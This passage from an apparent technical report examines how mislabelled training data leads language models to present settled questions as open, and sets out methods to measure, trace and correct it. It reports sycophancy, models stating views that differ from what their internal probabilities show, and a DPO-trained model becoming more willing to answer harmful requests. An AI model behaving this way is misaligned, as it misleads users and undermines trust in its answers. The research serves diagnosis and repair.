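The theory treats each question as having a position on a scale of how open it looks to the model. Settled questions form a bell curve at the low end and contested questions another at the high end, and the curves overlap. The model gives a balanced answer to any question above a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of contested questions it balances, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of settled questions it balances. The function z turns a share into a distance on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16)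 is about −1. Two formulas then describe the model:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the model gives balanced answers to settled and contested questions equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The model tends to give balanced answers when c is negative and tends not to when c is positive.

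| Model | Contested questions balanced | Settled questions balanced | d′ | c | Right form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 | 87.5% |
| Quick to balance | 95% | 25% | 2.32 | −0.49 | 85% |
| Slow to balance | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 | 85% |
| Confused | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of settled and contested questions. By that measure, the quick and slow models look equally good, although they need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues found a real example of this in a test of when to use software tools. Two models scored 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples.

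The earlier formula for reward with a penalty predicts the pattern that each kind of label error produces. The figures here assume that the starting model balances half of all questions and that β is 0.25. With no label errors, the trained model balances 98% of contested questions and 2% of settled ones, so d′ is 4.2. If graders mislabel 30% of each type, these rates become 83% and 17%, so d′ falls to 1.9 and c stays at 0. If they mislabel 30% of settled questions but only 5% of contested ones, the rates are 97% and 17%, so d′ is 2.9 and c is −0.49.

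A fall in d′ with an unchanged threshold fits errors in both directions, while a fall in d′ with a negative c fits mainly false-contested labels. A shift in the threshold with no fall in d′ fits label errors less well. It may instead occur because graders like balanced answers whatever the question, although unequal errors could have the same effect on questions whose status the model finds hard to judge. The worst result is a d′ below zero, which in this calculation occurs only when the two error rates add up to more than 1. A shift in the threshold cannot produce it.

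Experiments on other judgements support part of this. Dong and colleagues trained four open models on their tool questions. In all four, correct labels raised sensitivity (d′) and shuffled labels lowered it. They then trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that they had adjusted to approve of tools more readily. This moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity. But correct labels also moved the threshold, so a shift alone doesn't show that the labels were bad. A model that never learned the evidence would also have a low d′, so the comparison with the model before training matters.

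The calculation should cover charged and uncharged questions separately. In the earlier example of 850 settled questions, the reward favoured balancing all 50 charged ones and none of the rest. A model that learned this would have an overall false-alarm rate of 5.9%, which looks harmless, but its rate on charged questions would be 100%. (Rates of exactly 0 or 100% make z infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total.)

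The test also needs enough questions. With 100 contested and 100 settled questions, the margin of error on a d′ of 2.32 is about ±0.45, which is small enough to detect a fall to 1.05. With 20 of each, it is about ±1.0. Using 100 questions in each of the eight groups would require 800 in total. Asking the same 20 questions five times would not be equivalent to asking 100 different ones, because a model tends to treat a question the same way each time.

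These formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, describes a version that lets the widths differ. If the curve for contested questions were 25% wider than the curve for settled ones, the corrected sensitivity would be 2.28 for the original model and 2.41 for the one that is quick to balance, a difference that d′ does not show. Scoring how balanced each answer is, instead of only whether it is balanced, gives several thresholds to compare, which shows whether the curves are equally wide.

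### Tests that use only contested questions

The best-known published test of political balance covers half of this design. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 politically contentious topics, mostly from US politics. The requests in each pair come from opposing sides, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

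| Model | Even-handed | Opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Newer models have replaced all six since the test in November 2025, but the design has the same limit for any model. The share of answers with opposing views resembles a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. Opus 4.1's 46% therefore doesn't show how well it tells contested questions from settled ones. Its d′ would be about 1.95 if it added opposing views to 2% of settled questions, but zero if it added them to 46%.

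Adding settled topics without changing the scoring would penalize accurate models. For example, a model asked for the evidence that vaccines cause autism, and separately for the evidence that they don't, should give unequal answers, which would lower its score for even-handedness.

The answer key in *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats a settled question as contested. The benchmark treats all 2,941 of its questions as debatable, and scores separately whether an answer acknowledges a dispute and how many viewpoints it covers. One question is how crop circles form, and the viewpoints collected for it include that extraterrestrials made them. That question is settled, because people have repeatedly shown how they make crop circles. Human checkers confirmed that each viewpoint came from the source documents and addressed the question, but these checks don't establish that a viewpoint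 has any support. A model that presented the extraterrestrial theory as a serious view would score better than one that left it out.

### Searching for patterns automatically

A fixed list of questions can only find damage on topics its writers thought of. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had one model search for patterns in another. Their method, DISCO, starts with a hypothesis, such as "the model answers questions about nutrition without hedging". It generates a batch of new questions, counts the hedging words in the answers and runs a statistical test. It then either pursues that hypothesis or tries another.

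The danger in such a search is chance. An auditor who checks 100 topics on which a model behaves normally, at the usual 5% significance level, will find about five that look abnormal. DISCO limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported patterns that aren't real. It turns each test's p-value into a score,

E = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fix in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5 and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. The scores for successive batches multiply, so two strong batches give 25 and a weak third one lowers this to about 18. If a search covers 20 hypotheses and allows 10% false discoveries, the basic rule permits it to report five patterns only if each scores at least 20 / (0.1 × 5) = 40.

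Madras and colleagues describe their hedging tests as covering both controversial and settled topics, but the search instruction they print concerns only controversial ones. That instruction is to find subjects on which more than 33% of answers to contested questions contain no hedging words. In runs of 600 questions to GPT-4o-mini, the method reported an average of 12.0 patterns, 11.7 of which held up in a fresh test. Asking a model whether it over-hedges is a poor test, because when the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to describe its own habits, they got 7.5 patterns per run, and fewer than one held up.

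A developer could look for false balance by reversing the instruction and searching for settled subjects on which the model presents opposing views more than, say, 10% of the time. This would require a judge instead of a count of cautious words, because an answer can present two sides without using any such words.

### Graded levels of controversy

Many questions fall between clearly settled and clearly contested, and label errors may do the most harm on these. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) sorts 80 claims into four levels: true, consensus opinion, contested and false. It tests whether models will write fallacious arguments against a claim, not whether they balance their answers, but its levels suggest a way to test status labels. Its results also confirm that wording matters. Average refusal rates varied only between 23% and 27% across the levels, while changing how the request was framed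 could move a single model's rate by almost 100 percentage points.

For status, a useful scale would be the share of experts who reject the leading answer. Surveys of economists, like those in Koehler's experiments, already supply such figures. A developer can then fit a curve to the model's answers, much as Dong and colleagues did for their tool questions:

P(balanced answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − t)))

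Here s is the percentage of experts who dissent, t is the percentage at which the model balances half the time, and k is how sharply it switches. With k at 0.3 and t at 15, a model balances only 2% of questions with 2% dissent. If training lowers t to 5, it balances 29% of them. If training lowers k to 0.1 with t still at 15, it balances 21% of them and also fails to balance 11% of questions with 36% dissent. The curve can therefore distinguish a moved threshold from lost discrimination, as d′ and c do, and it also shows the level of dissent at which the threshold lies.

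A model's answers may not closely track how much experts agree. The models that Dong and colleagues tested responded to whether a tool would help but hardly to how much, so their answers changed in one step rather than gradually. A model might likewise treat a question as contested whenever there is any visible disagreement. Counting how many experts agree also works only for disputes about evidence, since a vote of specialists can't settle a moral question like euthanasia.

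### Checking what the model represents as settled

A model that gives a balanced answer about vaccines may have learned that the question is open, or it may be writing what graders rewarded. The simplest way to tell is to ask for a one-word answer and read the probabilities. If the model gives 98% to "false" for "vaccines cause autism" and still writes a survey of opinion, it is presenting the question as open despite giving one answer almost all the probability. In *Knowingly Wrong*, what the models wrote similarly differed from what they ranked highest.

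The probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers contain more information than the answer it picks. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, in 23 of 36 conditions they gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, but the probabilities still varied from text to text. OLMo 2 chose "AI" for 89% of chat messages when the options were in one order and for none when they were reversed, so Laubrock averaged over both orders.

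Researchers can also train a probe on a model's internal activity to distinguish true from false statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", Laubrock's probes were almost perfect in every model, although several models answered poorly before their later training. On authorship, later training made the models' answers less accurate on average, but the information in their internal activity on the text changed little. False-contested labels could likewise change how a model answers while leaving its knowledge intact.

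A probe may detect something simpler than belief. In the authorship test, a classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with predictions from wording alone. On most collections of true and false statements, those predictions are little better than chance, which suggests that truth probes detect more than wording. Probes for whether a question is settled or contested may be more likely to detect only wording, because people use different vocabulary for settled and contested subjects.

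The more serious problem is that probes can fail on sycophantic answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But when Llama-3.3-70B had changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55, near chance. Later training seems to contribute to the failure. Before it, the score was 0.74 for both the small and large Llama models. Afterwards, it was 0.59 for the small model and 0.62 for the large one. A model that hedges because graders preferred hedging may be in a similar state, so a probe trained on plain facts could miss the hedging.

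Training one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together restored good performance. A developer could similarly add examples in which a model is instructed to give balanced answers about facts it clearly knows, and does so. The training set would also need examples in which the model ignores such an instruction and answers directly, because *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on obedient answers can't distinguish the truth from whatever answer the instructions called for. Even then, the probe may work less well on difficult subjects, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes generalize less well as tasks become harder.

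All these methods are limited on contested questions. A probability near 50% may mean that the model has learned that the evidence is evenly divided or that it has learned nothing about the subject, and a question about values has no true answer to probe for. A belief test would also miss wrong labels that the model had come to represent as true, because its internal activity and its answers would agree. Only an outside answer key could show that both were wrong.

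### When the test repeats the graders' mistakes

Suppose graders mislabelled 20 of 100 settled questions as contested, and the model learned to give balanced answers to exactly those 20. If the same graders write the answer key, that model scores 100%, while a model that correctly answers all 100 directly scores 80%. A developer relying on this test would then choose the model that learned the graders' mistakes.

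Similar errors can occur even when different people are involved. The instruction that Madras and colleagues used includes, as a contested question, whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body. Controlled trials have generally found that the main fat in most of these oils doesn't raise the usual markers of inflammation. A plain "no" may therefore be the better answer, but the search would count it as overconfidence.

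Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared error. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models were more consistent than people, but they may also have learned from similar text and graders. Kanke makes the same point about two judges that agreed 94.7% of the time on whether a model had undercut its own answer with disclaimers. Only about 5% of answers did this, so the judges could easily agree on most of the rest. Their agreement was 0.45 out of 1 on a measure that corrects for chance.

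Disagreements between graders are often more useful than agreements. In a follow-up on 250 prompts, Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs down. A grader that accepts answers like that would be a poor choice for detecting over-hedging.

The best protection is to have the judge record only what an answer does, such as whether it states a conclusion and which views it presents as open, and not decide the question's status as settled or contested. The developer then compares this record with a key written by people outside the training process. For each question, the key should give the date, the evidence and the reason for the status, so that others can challenge it. Specialists can write the entries on evidence, but questions about values need writers with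 different political and moral views. If the writers can't agree on a question's status, the developer should report that question separately.

A developer can test the judge by mixing in answers with known faults, such as a polished survey of both sides of the vaccine question, and counting how many it catches. The developer can check the whole test in the same way, by deliberately training a small model on flipped status labels and running the test on it. If the test fails to flag that model, a clean result for the real model is little evidence that it is free of these effects.

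## Tracing the effects back to the labels and correcting them

A model that presents both sides of settled questions may have learned to do so from its original training text, from example answers or from its reward. Checking thousands of graders' choices takes a lot of work, so a developer should first find out when the habit appeared.

### Finding the stage where the habit begins

Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training, so they can run the same tests on every checkpoint. If a model gives balanced answers to 8% of politically charged settled questions after learning from example answers, and to 35% after training on graders' choices, those choices are the most likely cause of the increase.

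Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used this method to look for the origin of geopolitical bias. They took seven open models from American, French and Chinese companies and compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with its chat version. The models read short accounts of clashes between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the order of the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a preference between countries.

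In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, so the evidence for a shift in Qwen is much stronger than the evidence for a general pattern across models.

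A base model can also seem neutral because the test doesn't suit it. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its score means little. This problem would be worse in a test of false balance, since base models don't reliably write chatbot answers. Comparing one-word answers to "Is this settled?" would be safer, after checking that the model gives most of its probability to "yes" and "no". Bladon and Bent also told the chat models that there were valid perspectives on both sides. That barely affected their results, but in a test of false balance it would prompt the behaviour being tested.

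They could not tell which part of the later training was responsible, because few developers release the checkpoints in between. The OLMo models are an exception. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, showed little change in its preference for harmless options until direct preference optimisation (DPO), when the preference jumped. DPO trains the policy on graders' choices without a separate reward model. A related reasoning model also went through DPO but showed no such jump. Its DPO data ranked solutions to reasoning tasks instead of chat answers, which suggests that the data mattered more than the method.

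Agreement with users showed a similar pattern. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the effect of a user's stated opinion on OLMo 3.1 32B rose from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage. But *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that much of the bias in OLMo 3 7B was already present after pretraining. A developer who tests only the finished model could therefore blame graders for a bias the model learned from internet text.

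A model can also inherit the habit from another model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on answers written by larger ones that had learned a political or religious group's opinions. The smaller models picked up the preference even from answers that were not about opinion questions, so an audit of their own labels would find nothing wrong.

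### Auditing the labels

If the habit appears when the model trains on graders' choices, the developer can check a sample of those choices. The sample should be random within each topic, because a random sample of the whole dataset may contain very few questions on a small topic. It should include only comparisons between a direct answer and a balanced one, since a choice between two direct answers doesn't show whether the grader considered the question settled or contested.

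The auditors should have the same mix of expertise and views as the people who write the test's answer key, and should judge each question without seeing which answer the grader chose. They should judge whether the question was settled when the grader saw it and whether it is settled now, because its status may have changed. A grader who labelled the cause of stomach ulcers as contested in 1988 would have been right, but the same label would mislead a model trained today.

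Suppose the auditors check 200 comparisons about food safety and find that 160 of the questions are settled and 40 are contested. The graders had preferred the balanced answer on 48 of the settled questions and the direct answer on two of the contested ones. The two error rates are then

a = 48/160 = 30%

b = 2/40 = 5%

A single error rate of 25% would not show that nearly all the mistakes push the model towards balance. The estimate of a has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but the true value of b could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. To measure both well, the developer would have to include more contested questions than a random sample contains.

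The right response depends on why the graders made the mistakes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes graders who need feedback or retraining because they don't follow the instructions from instructions that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Better graders would not solve the second problem. For example, the instruction "Favour the answer with the strongest scientific support" doesn't help a grader judge answers about whether abortion should be legal.

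### Why disagreement doesn't make a question contested

Graders disagree for many reasons, so their disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is contested. If 20% of them choose at random and everyone else prefers a plain "no" to the vaccine question, 10% of the choices will still favour the balanced answer. Calling a question contested whenever graders disagree would take much less work than the audit, but it would mislabel the vaccine question.

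The same grader can score the same answer differently on different occasions. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such an answer can seem either appropriately balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator has in mind. A grader this inconsistent would label the same question settled on one day and contested on another.

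In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the two halves differed by more than random noise.

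This doesn't prove that the new majority was more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model. Consistency is a poor test of accuracy for status labels in particular, because a grader who calls every political question contested is perfectly consistent but would mislabel any that are settled. Filtering is more useful for choosing what to audit, starting with topics where the majority label depends on which graders remain.

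However, much of the disagreement between graders is genuine. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples had some disagreement, and less than a quarter of that disagreement was pure error. But graders can disagree about which answer is better while agreeing on the facts. Two graders may both know that vaccines don't cause autism, while one thinks a blunt "no" would put off a worried parent. Conversely, graders who share a political outlook may all choose the same direct answer about the minimum wage, even though economists disagree.

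Collecting more ratings from the same people may not help either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) compared annotators' labels with their self-evaluations and found that the errors mostly followed stable personal tendencies rather than the difficulty of the example.

### Estimating which labels caused the behaviour

An audit can find wrong labels but cannot show that they changed the model. Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most exact way to measure this would be to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do that for hundreds of thousands of examples. An influence function approximates it from the trained model:

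influence of example i = −(gradient of error on trusted examples) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of error on example i)

A gradient gives the direction of parameter change that increases an error fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves around the current parameters, and so how far they would move if one example were given slightly more weight. A positive result means that this extra weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples, so the example's label may be wrong.

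Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could find flipped labels in the training data of reward models. The models were trained on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. In one experiment, 6.6% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.2% were flipped to favour sycophantic ones. Influence functions ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. False balance is probably more like sycophancy than length, because recognising it depends on the question as well as the answer.

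The researchers then applied the method to the original labels. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, 38 to be correct and the rest to be ties. Of 100 comparisons chosen at random, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. Flipping all 100 suspicious labels automatically would therefore have corrected 47 but introduced 38 new errors. The method worked with as few as 50 trusted examples. When these came from a different dataset, however, its success rate on length fell from 80% to 62%. A developer trying to find wrong status labels would need trusted examples that closely match the training questions, including contested questions where the balanced answer is better.

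Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that DPO had made OLMo 2 7B more willing to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. To trace the cause, they measured the direction in which the model's internal activity differed between a harmful answer and a refusal. They then ranked all 378,341 training comparisons by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched that direction. An AI model had graded the answers, and many of the top-ranked comparisons were mislabelled, with compliance preferred to refusal. Xiao and Aranguri also retrained the model to check their conclusions.

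| Change to the training data | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random comparisons | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 random comparisons | 5.0% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 highest-ranked | 1.7% |

Removing or swapping the highest-ranked comparisons worked much better than doing the same to random ones, which is good evidence that the method found labels that contributed to the behaviour. Swapping random labels also helped somewhat, so some of the benefit of swapping didn't depend on finding the right labels. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by about four points, but removing them did not.

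If this method were applied to false balance, its ranking could flag correct labels on contested questions along with wrong labels on settled ones. The model may represent the difference between a direct answer and a balanced one in much the same way whether the question is about vaccines or euthanasia. Removing all the flagged labels could then teach the model to take sides on euthanasia. The developer would have to combine the ranking with an independent judgement of whether each question is settled or contested.

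Influence methods also work poorly on groups of similar errors. If 30 wrong labels on vaccines all have the same effect on the model, removing any one of them changes little, and each may look harmless. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns about this redundancy and adds that an influence score may not predict how much retraining would change the model. Its own check required training 270 very small models. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that interactions between examples mattered considerably, even for behaviours that seemed likely to depend on specific examples.

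The choice of attribution method can also affect the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that someone could pick the method that supports the conclusion they want. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that an approximation that needs less compute was better at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), whether an example is harmful may depend on the model. A list of bad labels from one model may therefore be wrong for another.

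### The experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have flipped only the label marking a question as settled or contested and trained a model on the result. Liu and colleagues come closest. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions where two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

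On reworded versions of the training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. On new questions, the same preference was weaker and stopped growing once one group supplied about 70% of the answers. If status labels have the same effect, a moderate excess of wrong labels could produce most of the spread to new topics. But these models chose between opinions, and none learned whether to present a question as open.

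Other researchers have flipped graders' choices without regard to whether the question was settled or contested. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses random flips at rates from 0 to 30%. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), flipping 10% of labels at random lowered a model's accuracy at ranking answers from 63.3% to 62.3%. When the flips depended on the answers' length, accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to chance. Balanced answers are usually longer than direct ones, so labelling settled questions as contested might do similar damage.

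A direct test could use 20 topics, each with 100 settled and 100 contested questions. Every question would have one direct answer and one balanced answer, equal in length and quality. Researchers would train on 15 topics and keep five for testing, with some politically charged topics in each group. They would flip 5, 15 or 30% of the labels on settled questions in some runs and on contested questions in others.

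The flips would either fall at random or cluster by topic. The training topics contain 1,500 settled questions, so a 5% error rate means 75 flips. In the clustered version, all 75 would fall in one topic, making 75% of its labels on settled questions wrong. At an overall error rate of 15%, three topics would each have that share of wrong labels, and at 30%, six would. This design would help show whether the error rate within a topic matters more than the overall rate.

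The earlier formula for reward with a penalty gives testable predictions. The table assumes that the starting model gives balanced answers to half of all questions, that β is 0.25, that the model can recognise each question's topic and whether the question is settled or contested, and that training on one topic doesn't affect answers on another.

| Settled questions mislabelled | Settled questions balanced, random errors | Settled questions balanced, clustered errors |
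|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 8% (88% in one topic) |
| 15% | 5.7% | 19% (88% in three topics) |
| 30% | 17% | 36% (88% in six topics) |

With clustered errors, the model should still give balanced answers to only 1.8% of settled questions on the five unseen topics. A higher rate would be evidence that the habit had spread. If the rate rose only on charged topics, the model would probably have learned a surface rule, while a rise on all five would suggest that it had become more timid in general.

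Two directions, two patterns and three error rates make 12 conditions, and a version with correct labels makes 13. A fourteenth should flip labels between two answers of the same form but different quality, to measure how much harm any wrong label does. Five random seeds per condition make 70 training runs, which is practical for a small model. Runs with the same seed should use the same questions and starting model, but the topics that receive clustered errors should change between seeds. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a similar control, with the same flipped labels for every method it compares.

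Finally, the researchers should retrain some of the damaged models on correct labels to see whether the habit disappears.

### Relabelling and retraining

Relabelling can correct both random and patterned errors and update outdated labels, but it only helps if the new graders don't share the original graders' mistakes. Relabelling everything is usually too expensive, so a developer would start with the topics where the audit found the highest error rates.

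Correcting the labels may not be enough if training continues from the damaged model. Liu and colleagues gave models a strong political preference and then trained them further on an even mix of answers from both sides. Supervised fine-tuning on this mix removed the preference, but DPO left it almost intact. With DPO, the most extreme models returned to neutral only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side. If questions were mislabelled as settled or contested, it would be safer to return to the checkpoint before the faulty stage and repeat that stage with the corrected labels.

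### Repairs that trust the majority

Automatic relabelling costs less than relabelling by hand. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two sets of human choices and flipped every label that conflicted with the model's scores, which was 25% of one set and 20% of the other. Policies trained on the relabelled sets improved more than those trained on the originals.

Automatic relabelling works when most labels on similar questions are right. In the earlier example of 50 politically charged questions, graders had mislabelled 30. A reward model trained on those labels would score the balanced answer higher for all 50, so relabelling would keep the 30 errors and flip the 20 correct labels.

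Filters that discard suspicious examples have the same weakness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that drops examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples. On a safety dataset with artificially flipped labels, it cut the reward model's average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern, as they would if graders treated a whole topic as contested.

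Automatic tools may also overstate how many labels are wrong. The tool Pan and colleagues used flagged 39% of the Anthropic dataset, while the human checkers in Min and colleagues' study found 13 mislabelled comparisons in a random sample of 100 from the dataset's helpfulness section. The two studies used different parts of the data and defined errors differently, but the gap is a good reason not to treat flagged examples as proven mistakes.

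Some training methods limit the effect of wrong labels without identifying which labels are wrong. *Learning Where It Matters* compares ordinary DPO with two such methods, Dr.DPO and its own GAPO. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that a small model ranked correctly after training.

| Method | No flips | 20% flipped at random | 20% flipped by length | 40% flipped by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
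| DPO | 63.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | 66.8 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |

Dr.DPO and GAPO both beat ordinary DPO when the errors were random. When 20% of labels were flipped by length, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, and at 40%, GAPO did no better than ordinary DPO. A developer who chose a method because it withstood random errors could make the damage worse when the errors follow a pattern.

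### Changing what graders score

Graded labels can reduce the effect of labelling errors on borderline questions. Suppose a grader rates how open a question is from 0 to 1, and gives 0.55 when the right value is 0.45. With only two classes and a cut-off at 0.5, that mistake changes the label from settled to contested and reverses the reward. With a graded target, it moves the best answer by only 0.1. But a grader who thinks the link between vaccines and autism is an open question would still give a badly wrong grade.

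*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded comparisons between answers. A model scored 0.804 on a standard test with a quarter of the labels replaced at random, 0.757 with half replaced, and 0.532, near chance, with all replaced. Systematic shifts in the grades made little difference, perhaps because they left most of the answers in the same order. Graders who rated only political questions as too open would change the order, so this result is weak evidence that patterned errors are harmless.

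A more radical change would be to score how well an answer uses the evidence instead of whether it is direct or balanced. The grader would check that the answer describes the main studies correctly, includes the best objection and draws a conclusion no stronger or weaker than the studies support. In the MMR example, answer B would lose because it reports what parents and health agencies believe but omits the studies themselves. The grader would not need to decide first whether the question was settled.

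Judging each question by the studies on it would remove errors that come from judging it by its topic or by how much people argue about it. It would not help a grader who misreads the studies, and it would make each judgement slower and more dependent on expertise. The model might also learn to cite impressive studies that don't support its conclusion. For a question about values, such as euthanasia, the grader could check the facts but would still need a separate rule on whether the model should take a side. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with scoring the form of the answer.

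### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If an audit has measured a and b, a developer can adjust the rewards without changing any labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive such a correction for programs that check mathematical answers. The same algebra works for status labels. Let y be 1 if the grader labelled the question contested and 0 if the grader labelled it settled. Then

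corrected reward for a balanced answer = (y − a) / (1 − a − b)

and a direct answer earns 1 minus that amount. On average, the corrected reward for balancing equals q, the true chance that the question is contested.

In the food-additive example, with q at 0.4, a at 0.3 and b at 0.05, a balanced answer now earns 1.08 points under a contested label and −0.46 under a settled one. Its average falls from 0.56 to 0.40, while a direct answer averages 0.60, so training favours the direct answer, which is the right form.

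The correction needs a separate error rate for each topic. Among the 50 charged questions, a was 0.6. If b is 0.05 and the developer uses the overall rate of 0.035 for a, a balanced answer to a settled question in this group still earns 0.62 on average. With the group's own rate, it earns zero on average. The formula can therefore correct for wrong labels even when most of the settled questions in a group are mislabelled, provided the audit has found the pattern.

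Cai and colleagues assumed in their theory that error rates don't vary with content, so they also tested rates that do. They trained a small mathematics model with a verifier that wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without correction, the model's average score across six tests fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With two versions of the correction, it rose to 31.2% and 31.9%. Overestimating the error rates made the version based on this formula less effective, because the formula then divides by a smaller number, which makes the rewards more erratic.

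Rescaling rewards, a common step in reinforcement learning, could cancel the correction for status labels. Many algorithms rescale the rewards for several answers to the same question so that their average and spread are always the same. Those answers all share one status label, so rescaling would preserve which form of answer the label favoured but discard the corrected amounts. The developer would have to use the corrected rewards without rescaling them, as Cai and colleagues do for a related reason.

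Even then, the correction works only on average across questions that look alike to the model. It can't identify which labels are wrong, and it becomes less stable as a + b approaches 1. At exactly 1, graders label settled and contested questions "contested" at the same rate, so the labels contain no information about which questions are settled, and the developer needs new labels.
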